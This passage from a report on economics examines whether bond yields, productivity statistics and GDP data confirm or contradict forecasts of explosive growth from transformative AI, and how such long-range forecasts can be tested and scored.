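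Changes in expected growth also explained at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes. Chow and colleagues reply that transformative AI would be a large enough shock to outweigh every other influence on rates. That is a good reply if investors are nearly certain of explosive growth, but if they see only a 10% chance, the effect would be 0.3 points, which would be easy to miss.

### Bond yields when AI companies release new models

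Another approach is to look at how yields move when investors learn something about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; revised July 2026) examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and they were still lower six weeks later. If good news about AI raises expected growth, yields should have risen.

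Andrews and Farboodi separate good news from bad using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer around 17 of the releases and further away around the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around those 17. Andrews and Farboodi compared this fall with yield movements around 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates and found that the chance of so large a movement within 15 trading days of a release was under 1%. The result weakens over longer periods, and leaving out certain pairs or trios of releases makes it statistically insignificant. However, an earlier version of the paper that covered only 2023 and 2024 also found falling yields, and the fall after good news appears in 2025 alone, although less precisely.

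In the simplest model, with θ at 2, each release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 points. Neither reading is believable as a full explanation. On the first, thirty such releases would cut expected growth by 1.5 points, which is most of the growth per person that a rich country normally achieves. On the second, they would cut the annual chance by 2.9 points, so investors in 2022 must have seen a nearly 60% chance of one of these extremes within 30 years.

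Andrews and Farboodi therefore consider explanations in which good news about AI lowers yields without lowering expected growth. Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), argue that faster growth makes government debt safer, because tax revenue rises with the economy while much public spending does not. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt and could lower ordinary Treasury yields by 0.7 points. The reported fall of 0.09 points over 15 days would then require only about 0.01 points of extra growth.

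But if releases made American debt safer, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper, and Andrews and Farboodi find no clear sign of that. The effect is also limited, because yields can fall only until the risk premium is gone. It might offset the rise in yields from an extra half point of expected growth, but not from 30% growth.

Other explanations depend on who gets the gains. In a model by Caleb Maresca, AI makes shareholders richer, while bondholders expect it to hurt their wages and so save more, which lowers interest rates. Ricardo Caballero suggests that the gains go to wealthy households, who save a larger share of what they receive. Both explanations would fit falling yields, but they would be more convincing if share prices had jumped. Andrews and Farboodi find that the S&P 500 and the share price of the chip maker Nvidia behaved much as they did around random dates.

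In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren finds that yields fall around the release of closed models and rise around the release of open ones, which anyone can download. The difference might arise because open models spread the gains more widely, but comparing so few releases provides only weak evidence for this. The studies make it likely that bond investors pay attention to AI, but don't establish whether those investors expect faster or slower growth.

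### Where real yields stand

| Bond | Date | Real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 30-year TIPS | end of 2021 | −0.6% |
| 10-year TIPS | end of 2022 | 1.6% |
| 30-year TIPS | 17 July 2026 | 2.87% |
| 10-year TIPS, auction | 23 July 2026 | 2.44% |
| 10-year TIPS, auction | September 2026 | 2.65% |
| 10-year TIPS, auction | 19 November 2026 | 2.90% |

The November yield was the highest at a ten-year TIPS auction since July 2002, according to the German report *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026). The July yield on 30-year TIPS was the highest since the government reintroduced them in 2010 (Richter, *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*, 2026).

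Chow and colleagues fitted a line relating past real interest rates to the growth that followed. With rates at their end-of-2022 level, the line predicted American growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade, though they warned against taking that figure seriously. At a yield of 2.9%, the same line predicts growth of about 4% a year.

But most of the rise has more ordinary causes. Towfighi (2026), in *30-year US Treasury yield hits highest level in 19 years*, attributes the May jump in yields on ordinary Treasuries to inflation from the war with Iran, government deficits and expected increases in central bank rates. TIPS protect their owners from inflation, but not from the rate increases a central bank uses to fight it.

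Central banks can also push yields down. Richter attributes the −0.6% yield of 2021 to the Federal Reserve, which bought a large part of the small TIPS market during the pandemic and still held 17.6% of it in July 2026. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, a yield of −0.6% would mean investors expected people to get 1.6% poorer every year for three decades. That is implausible, so the formula is unreliable for inferring small differences in expected growth.

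### Who sets the rate, and what they would do with the money

Some people in the AI industry expect very fast growth, but interest rates do not yet reflect their expectations. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin discusses one possible reason, which is that there are too few of them to move rates. They can save less, but that has little effect on a $31.8 trillion Treasury market, and banks will not lend to them against the income they expect from an AI boom.

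Investors who expect higher rates could borrow long-term bonds and sell them. If real yields rose from 2.9% to 4.9%, a bond with a single payment in 30 years would lose 44% of its value, and they could profit by buying it back at the lower price. But the bet pays off only once other investors change their minds, and a fund that correctly predicted what would happen in 2045 could run out of money long before then. The winnings would also arrive when the fund's investors needed them least, or not at all if the danger was extinction.

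If the gains go to a few owners, the formula should use how much richer bond buyers expect to become, rather than average growth. Unequal gains can push rates either way. The Bank for International Settlements' *Annual Economic Report 2026* simulates four futures for AI in an economy where some households spend more of their income than others. The real interest rate consistent with a stable economy in 2040 seems to stay at or below about 2% in all four, even with transformative AI. In Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), however, one-year rates rise to between 10% and 16% before such AI arrives if each household's share of AI labour will depend on its wealth.

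Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. For instance, if AI led to treatments that added decades to life, people might save more now to pay for them. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could keep extra money valuable no matter how rich people became, in which case expected growth would not raise rates.

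These objections all concern savers, but borrowers also affect interest rates. If a robot paid for itself in about a year, as Davidson and Hadshar expect, a factory owner would be willing to borrow at 20%. If enough owners did so, interest rates would be very high regardless of who received the profits, unless those profits created new savings just as quickly. It is therefore hard to explain away low yields by inequality alone.

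Some of this borrowing has begun. Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh* reports that big technology companies have issued more than $300 billion of bonds, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas compares to increasing the supply of long-term Treasuries by over 10%. A 2026 Reuters column cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI investment will reach $7.6 trillion over five years. Spending on that scale can raise interest rates even if the investments later return less than expected.

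*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) concludes from this spending and from industry forecasts that expected growth is high but very uncertain. This is compatible with moderate bond yields because uncertainty lowers interest rates. Technology executives may also be more optimistic than bond investors.

### Which forecasts current yields count against

Yields near 3% are strong evidence that bond investors as a group are not confident of explosive growth in the next 30 years. If they were certain that growth would be 2.5% until 2030 and then 15% for six years, roughly the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the ten-year real yield would be about 11% with θ at 1, or 6% with θ at 0.53. Nobody who was sure that output would follow Roodman's curve towards infinity in 2047 would lend until 2056 at 2.87%. In July 2026, ten-year and 30-year TIPS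 yields together implied a real rate of only about 3.1% from 2036 to 2056.

The evidence against a moderate chance of explosive growth is much weaker. It depends on what the 30-year yield would be without AI, which nobody can observe. If it would be 2.5%, AI accounts for 0.4 points, and investors in the earlier example see a 12% chance of ten years of 30% growth. If it would be 1.5%, the chance is 37%. Deficits and central bank policy probably explain much of the difference, so these figures are closer to upper limits than to estimates. Even so, current yields are consistent with investors considering explosive growth a serious possibility, as Davidson does.

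Yields can't show which of the smaller forecasts is right. Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year would raise real rates by less than a tenth of a point, and the extra 0.3 points in Jones and Tonetti's historical simulation would raise them by at most about 0.3 if θ is no more than 1. Ten-year TIPS yields moved by more than either amount between July and November 2026. We would also expect yields of about 3% if investors agreed with the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey, and if those economists are wrong about AI, the investors are probably wrong too. Hanson thought his emulation economy might be a century away, so it would mostly come after even the longest US government bonds mature.

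## Testing the forecasts against economic data

Statistics on output and productivity record what has happened, unlike bond yields, which reflect what investors expect. A forecast of 30% growth in a particular year is easy to check once the year is over. Most other forecasts are harder, either because the gain they predict is smaller than the economy's usual fluctuations or because they predict nothing unusual for decades. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021), first circulated in 2015, the Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus therefore looked for changes that should appear before the predicted growth.

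### Nordhaus's tests

By an economic singularity, Nordhaus means a boundary beyond which better computing and AI make growth rise faster and faster. The published version proposes six signs that an economy is approaching it:

- Capital easily replaces labour, with an elasticity of substitution above one.
- Productivity growth rises.
- Capital's share of income rises.
- Capital grows faster than output, perhaps by a widening margin.
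- The share of information capital, such as computers and software, rises.
- More productivity growth goes unrecorded in standard economic accounts.

Hanson describes a simulation from the paper in *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on his blog. The workforce is constant, capital becomes 10% more effective each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Growth accelerates although the pace of innovation never changes, because income shifts towards the input that is improving. With the simplifying assumption that capital grows in step with output, these numbers imply

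growth = 10% × capital's share / labour's share

and capital's share rises by 2% of its own value every year.

| Years from start | Capital's share of income | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 3% |
| 18 | 33% | 5% |
| 39 | 50% | 10% |
| 59 | 75% | 30% |

In this example, the shift in income would be obvious decades before growth reached 30%.

According to Hanson, the data contradicted four of the six predictions in Nordhaus's draft. For instance, productivity growth was slowing. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity would not happen before 2100.

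Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the exercise every month. It keeps three of Nordhaus's tests and adds others, for a total of 12 indicators. The researchers fit a trend to each indicator up to 2019, then simulate how it might have moved since if the trend had stopped in 2010. An indicator above 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence of a transformation, and one between 80% and 95% as mild evidence. Anything in the bottom fifth counts against it. The results for July 2026 were:

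| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | growth in output, TFP, labour productivity and energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |
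| Contradictory | none |

If nothing had changed and the indicators were unrelated, two or three of the 12 would still rate mild or strong by chance. Six do, but three of those measure information capital in different ways. Both series rated strong were already rising before 2019, and a series that keeps rising can get a high rating because the simulations assume the rise stopped. None of the indicators of output or productivity has moved. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

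Capital's share of output is also a poor guide to which forecast is right. In Jones and Tonetti's data, it rose to 42% as machines took over tasks, yet growth did not accelerate. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that labour's share fell to 53.0% that quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Automation could explain this, but so could anything else that raises profits faster than wages.

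The lab dropped Nordhaus's test of the ratio of capital to output because the ratio could move either way. It could rise at first if firms buy computers before those computers produce much. But in an economy that doubled every year, each dollar of equipment would have to yield at least $0.69 of new equipment a year, so the equipment could be worth at most about 1.4 years of output. American manufacturers now use about 2.1 years' worth, so the ratio would eventually have to fall.

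### American growth in 2026

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Output rose by about 1.06% in three months, which compounds to 4.3% over a year. The first estimate, a month earlier, was 3.4%. The 0.9-point revision is as large as the highest annual gain in labour productivity that the OECD team forecast in 2024 from AI.

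Growth in the second quarter was 2.2%. The rate has swung widely, from 0.1% in early 2025 to 4% in the next quarter and 0.2% at the end of that year (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*).

Labour productivity growth is steadier when measured over a full year than over a quarter. In the third quarter, productivity was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The quarterly growth rate was 3.6%, but that preliminary figure predates the upward revision to GDP. The Tribune reports average growth of 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

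Productivity has grown faster than in the previous business cycle, but AI cannot explain most of the difference. The faster growth is measured from 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared, and growth over the latest year was no faster than the average since then. AI could still be adding to growth if other causes have weakened. If growth would otherwise have stayed at 1.5%, AI and all other causes of extra growth together added 0.6 percentage points in the latest year.

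Even the average since 2019 is uncertain. In late 2025, Anthropic's researchers estimated it at about 1.8%. One more year of 2.1% growth could not have raised the average to 2.2%, so most of the difference must come from revised data or a different measure.

### Building data centres and using AI

National accounts record what firms spend on buildings, computers and software, but they don't separately record what firms gain from using AI. dpa-AFX's *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026) quotes Michael Pearce, chief US economist at the consultancy Oxford Economics, who attributes the strong quarter to "the rampant AI boom" and a stronger economy elsewhere. He expects growth to depend increasingly on investment in AI and defence, and on firms restocking. His comments support a large role for investment in AI, but they don't include estimates of how much either that investment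 or the use of AI adds to growth.

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported chips. The whole amount counts as investment, but statisticians subtract the imports, so GDP rises by $40 million. It rises in the quarter when the work takes place, even if nobody ever uses the building. Output per hour hardly changes during construction, because the builders' hours rise along with their output.

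If the data centre later helps office workers get more done, labour productivity rises. TFP rises only if the gain exceeds what the extra equipment would normally produce. A building boom can therefore raise GDP a year or more before productivity rises, and can do so even if the AI turns out to be useless.

The third-quarter figures partly fit this pattern. Spending by American consumers and private investors grew at an annual rate of 5.8%, faster than GDP, and imports rose.

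Construction also raises growth only while it is speeding up. If the company builds one such data centre every year, GDP is $40 million higher each year than it would be without them, but construction adds nothing to growth after the first year. For investment in AI to keep adding half a percentage point to growth, domestic spending on it has to rise every year by half a percent of GDP. The contribution disappears when spending levels off and becomes negative when spending falls.

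### How many years a forecast needs

A few good years don't establish a new trend because productivity growth varies so much from year to year. Suppose it scatters around its trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so that about two years in three fall within 1.5 points of the trend. Suppose also that the old trend is known exactly and that each year's deviation is independent. To detect a lasting rise of d points with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing it, an observer needs about

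years = (4.93 / d)²

| Forecast | Extra growth, points a year | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.1 | 2,400 |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical trend | 0.3 | 270 |
| OECD team, 2024 | 0.4–0.9 | 30–150 |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | 1.0–1.2 | 17–24 |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | 1.8 | 8 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario in 2030 | about 12 | 1 |

With ten years of data, economists can detect a change in annual productivity growth only if it is about 1.6 percentage points or more. Acemoglu's and the OECD team's forecasts predict smaller changes over roughly a decade, so national productivity figures alone cannot confirm them. The rise in growth from 1.5% to 2.2% since 2019 is also inconclusive, because on the same assumptions chance alone would produce a difference that large over nearly seven years about one time in nine.

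A real acceleration in productivity can also end. The computer boom that began in 1996 lasted about a decade, and growth slowed from 2007. Someone who concluded in 2000 that the trend had permanently risen would have been wrong.

### A soaring output that GDP hardly shows

To combine millions of products into one growth rate, statisticians weight each product by how much people spend on it. A product that becomes extremely cheap loses its weight, even if people use a lot of it.

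Take an economy that spends $1 on computing and $99 on everything else. Output of everything else grows by 2% a year at constant prices. Output of computing doubles every year, but its price falls by three quarters, so spending on it halves. With weights updated every year, as in the American accounts, the results are:

| Year | Computing output | Spending on computing | Measured GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
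| 0 | 1 | $1.00 | not applicable |
| 1 | 2 | $0.50 | 2.6% |
| 2 | 4 | $0.25 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 8 | $0.13 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 32 | $0.03 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 1,024 | $0.001 | 2.0% |

Computing output rises a thousandfold while measured growth settles back to 2%, an effect of Baumol's cost disease. If statisticians had kept the spending weights of year 0, they would have reported growth of 82% in year 10. The 2% figure is more sensible, because buyers who pay almost nothing for another unit of computing probably gain little from it.

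A forecast must therefore specify its measure of output. Slow GDP growth would not rule out Binder's yearly doubling of physical output, or explosive growth in energy use or chip production.

GDP leaves out other gains for less defensible reasons. Suppose a woman used to pay an adviser $200 to prepare her tax return and now gets the same help from a free chatbot. She spends the $200 on restaurant meals, and the adviser finds work in a restaurant. GDP stays about the same, although she now has both the tax return and the meals.

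New products cause a similar problem. When a drug for a previously untreatable disease goes on sale, GDP includes what patients and insurers pay for it, but not the much larger amount many patients would have been willing to pay. Improvements to existing products are also hard to record. If a $20 software subscription does twice as much this year for the same price, measured output rises only if statisticians notice the improvement and treat it as a price cut.

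GDP also leaves out things nobody sells, such as parents' care for their children, clean air, and a mathematical proof that an AI company gives away. It would also be hard to decide whether to count Hanson's ems as people or equipment.

Nordhaus's sixth test concerns gains that GDP misses. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has left it out for now because no regular data exist, but plans to add it using GDP-B, its project to measure such gains. GDP's omissions could hide much of a modest gain. They are less likely to hide an explosion across the whole economy, since new factories, power plants and houses have buyers and prices.

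### How early an observer could see acceleration

AI research might accelerate before the economy does. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* calculates how soon an observer could tell accelerating research from steady progress, under conditions that favour the observer. In its model, useful ideas arrive at random intervals. The average interval stays the same under steady progress, while under acceleration each new idea shortens it by a fixed percentage.

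The observer records every idea at the moment it arrives, knows the original rate and the exact size of the possible speed-up, and makes one decision after a fixed number of ideas. For at most a 5% chance of error in either case, the number needed is approximately

ideas needed = 3.2 / ℓ^(2/3)

where ℓ is the proportional speed-up from each idea, and the formula is most accurate when ℓ is small. If each idea has only an eighth of the effect, the observer needs just four times as many ideas, because the shortening of the intervals accumulates. Smaller ideas also arrive more often for the same overall pace of progress, so the observer can decide sooner.

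The paper illustrates this with AI whose capability initially doubles about every 4.5 months:

| Improvement from each idea | Ideas needed | Months until the decision | Months left before capability becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

When the observer decides, most of the expected time still lies ahead if there are many small ideas, but the warning comes nearly at the end if there are a few large ones. After nine doublings, ideas arrive more than ten times as fast as at the start.

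There may not be enough warning to prepare. If each idea doubles capability, a response that takes 12 months has a 95% chance of being ready in time only if it begins while the average wait is still at least 5.6 months. The illustration starts at 4.5 months, which is already too late for that.

Real observers would do worse. If they did not know the original rate, they would probably need about 59% more ideas, though the paper does not prove this. If they did not know the minimum size of the speed-up, no test with a fixed number of ideas could guarantee a low error rate. The calculation also does not cover acceleration that starts at an unknown date.

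Outsiders also cannot see every useful idea. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, then withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. The number of manuscripts does not measure the number of breakthroughs. The paper's dates concern AI capability rather than GDP, and it presents them as illustrations, not forecasts.

A similar calculation for GDP gives much longer times. Suppose growth starts at 3% and follows a curve with Roodman's B of 0.55, again with random yearly deviations of 1.5 points. Even an observer who knew the exact shape of the curve would need about 24 years of data to distinguish it from steady growth. By then, growth would be about 5% a year, and the curve would reach infinity about 36 years later.

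### Signs that should come first

O'Neill and colleagues plot GDP per person from 2025 to 2050 under five published forecasts. They apply each study's average growth rate from the first year, so the paths separate immediately. This makes the endpoints easy to compare, but it is misleading as a test because growth in the high forecasts may start slowly and accelerate later. In Jones and Tonetti's historical simulation, paths with completely different endings look alike for about 75 years.

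Earlier signs have to come from the mechanism behind each forecast:

| Forecast | Early sign | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI research sustains its own acceleration | each point on the ECI raises research productivity by about 15% | about 9% on average since February 2025 |
| Machines replace workers throughout production | capital's share of each dollar spent on electronics, including suppliers, rises towards 100% | flat or slightly falling |
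| Factories and robots double yearly | electricity generation grows by about 19% a year | growth slightly above its historical average |
| Automation spreads at the computer industry's pace | machines take over about 4% of remaining tasks a year | Jones and Tonetti's data end by 2023 |

The electronics measure is the most useful of these for testing forecasts of 30% growth. When someone buys a computer, part of the price pays workers at the manufacturer, the chip maker and the mine. If machines did all that work, the whole price would go to owners of capital, and the industry could copy itself without people. A rising capital share in the whole economy is much weaker evidence of this kind of automation, because it could also come from high profits in industries that still need workers.

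The research threshold offers the earliest warning but depends on uncertain estimates of how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues note that the computing needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. A clear increase in that pace, without faster growth in computing or staff, would be evidence of acceleration. They ask AI companies to publish how fast algorithms improve inside their laboratories, how they divide research spending among people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

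### Scoring a forecast that may never come due

The Brier score grades a probability forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as one if the event happens and zero if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65% chance once sufficiently capable AI exists, and Clancy gave it 10% to 20%. If such AI arrives and explosive growth follows, Besiroglu scores 0.12 and Clancy, at the midpoint of 15%, scores 0.72. If explosive growth doesn't follow, Besiroglu scores 0.42 and Clancy scores 0.02. If such AI never arrives, neither forecast can be scored.

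Whether explosive growth happens would be limited evidence about who reasons better. Explosive growth would favour Besiroglu's odds by about four to one, and its absence would favour Clancy's by a little over two to one. Scoring each step of a forecast separately is more informative, and Davidson's forecast allows this because it multiplies the probabilities of separate steps. For example, he gives a 45% chance that AI will be able to do any remote job by 2080, which can be checked whatever happens to growth.

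Forecasts of AI's contribution have a different problem, because nobody can observe the same economy without AI. If American TFP grows by 1% a year until 2034, Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add 0.07 points a year could be right or badly wrong. Researchers can instead check the numbers he multiplied to get it, such as the share of work firms find profitable to hand to AI and how much that lowers their costs. Comparing similar firms that adopt AI at different times would also help.

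We can test a distant forecast early if it implies probabilities for nearer dates. A 50% chance of an event within 50 years, with the same chance each year, implies a 13% chance within ten, so a decade without the event would be weak evidence against the forecast. Caplan's prediction that the world economy will never double in a year has no end date, so a single such doubling would disprove it, but no number of ordinary years can prove it right.

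### Bets and track records

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, has a public bet on productivity with Robert Gordon, an economist who expects slow growth. Brynjolfsson wins if output per hour in American nonfarm business grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from early 2020 to the end of 2029. Reported growth has averaged 2.2% a year so far, so he would win with growth of only about 1% a year from now on. A win would show that Gordon was too pessimistic about productivity, but not that AI was the reason.

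Karger and colleagues' survey contains forecasts that can be checked at about the same time. The economists' median forecast for American growth in 2025–2029 is 2.5% a year, with a typical 80% range of 1% to 4%. If growth averages near the latest quarter's 4.3%, that forecast will have been clearly too low. An average close to 2.5% would fit the forecast but would not test their much more important forecasts for the 2040s.

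Betting on explosive growth is awkward because, as with bonds, the winnings would arrive when the winner needed them least. A sceptic could instead pay $100 now to someone who expects explosive growth, and receive a larger sum in 2040 if it hasn't happened. But the sceptic would have to trust that person to pay.

Economists find it hard to forecast growth even for a quarter that has already ended. Just before the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, they expected 3.1%, according to dpa-AFX, and the revised figure was 1.2 points higher. Extrapolations over decades have been less accurate, mostly because they predicted acceleration too early. Von Foerster's extrapolation gave 13 November 2026 as the date when population would become infinite, and that date has passed. World output has also grown more slowly since 1960 than Roodman's curve would have predicted.

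Forecasts of AI have more often moved to earlier dates, though Hinton's prediction about radiologists was far too early. O'Neill and colleagues report that the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 in April 2026. Nobody can score that forecast until such a system exists, but a shift of 30 years in about six years suggests that forecasters either underestimated AI progress at first or have since overreacted to it.

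O'Neill and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey in which computer scientists gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. If 2027 passes without such machines, that will be weak evidence about the survey's accuracy, because the respondents gave that outcome a 90% chance.
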